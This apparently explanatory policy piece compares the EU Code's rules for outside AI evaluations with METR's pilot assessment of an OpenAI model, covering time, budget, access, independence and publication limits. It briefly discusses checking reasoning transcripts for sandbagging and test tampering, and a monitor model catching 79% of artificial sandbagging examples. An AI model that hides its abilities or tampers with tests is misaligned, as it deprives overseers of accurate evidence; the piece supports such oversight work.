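The EU Code requires developers to involve independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model counts as similarly safe or an early search finds no qualified evaluators. It also lists what any evaluation team should receive. The table compares some of these requirements with METR's assessment. METR called the assessment a pilot, and it took place before the AI Office could enforce the Act.

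| | EU Code | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffold | At least equivalent to expected use | METR's scaffold, with limited checks of two others |
| Budget | Adequate for long, parallel and repeated runs | 32 million tokens per attempt |
| Suppressed abilities | Access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards | OpenAI's assurance that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities |
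| Later improvement | A safety margin of no fixed size | A six-month forecast |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Two weeks |

In practice, METR had less than two full weeks for testing. It received an early version of the model on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR already had its tasks and scaffold, so it needed less time than a team starting from scratch. But a schedule like this leaves little time to improve a scaffold or investigate a surprising failure, either of which can raise a score considerably.

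A tester also needs to see how the model reached its answers. OpenAI gave METR access to versions with visible reasoning, and METR examined 81 transcripts for signs that the model was concealing its abilities or tampering with the tests. METR found none, but described its evidence on deliberate underperformance as weak. For part of the review, METR used another model that had caught 79% of artificial examples of deliberate underperformance in an earlier test. METR hoped to check the reasoning in all its main runs in future evaluations.

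That access came without a guarantee that OpenAI would not keep the data. A developer that keeps a tester's private tasks could contaminate later tests. Under the EU Code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission.

Companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, but access does not guarantee useful results, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. If a model fails all 100 attacks in an auditor's test, it may lack the ability, or it may be refusing, sandbagging or struggling with an unsuitable scaffold. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs a version without safeguards, time to try other scaffolds, and knowledge of the best methods the developer's staff have found. The auditor would also have to check that the developer had disclosed those methods, perhaps by interviewing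 its researchers or looking at records of internal use.

The people who do this work also need to be independent. The EU Code's definition excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially or whose conclusions the developer controls. Under the US accord, the companies hire their own auditors. A small specialist that earned most of its income from a single AI company would find it harder to report that the company's tests were inadequate than a large firm with many clients would.

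Finally, testers must be able to publish what they find. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For evaluators who get access after a model's release, the EU Code normally limits any delay in publication to 30 business days from when the developer learns of the findings.
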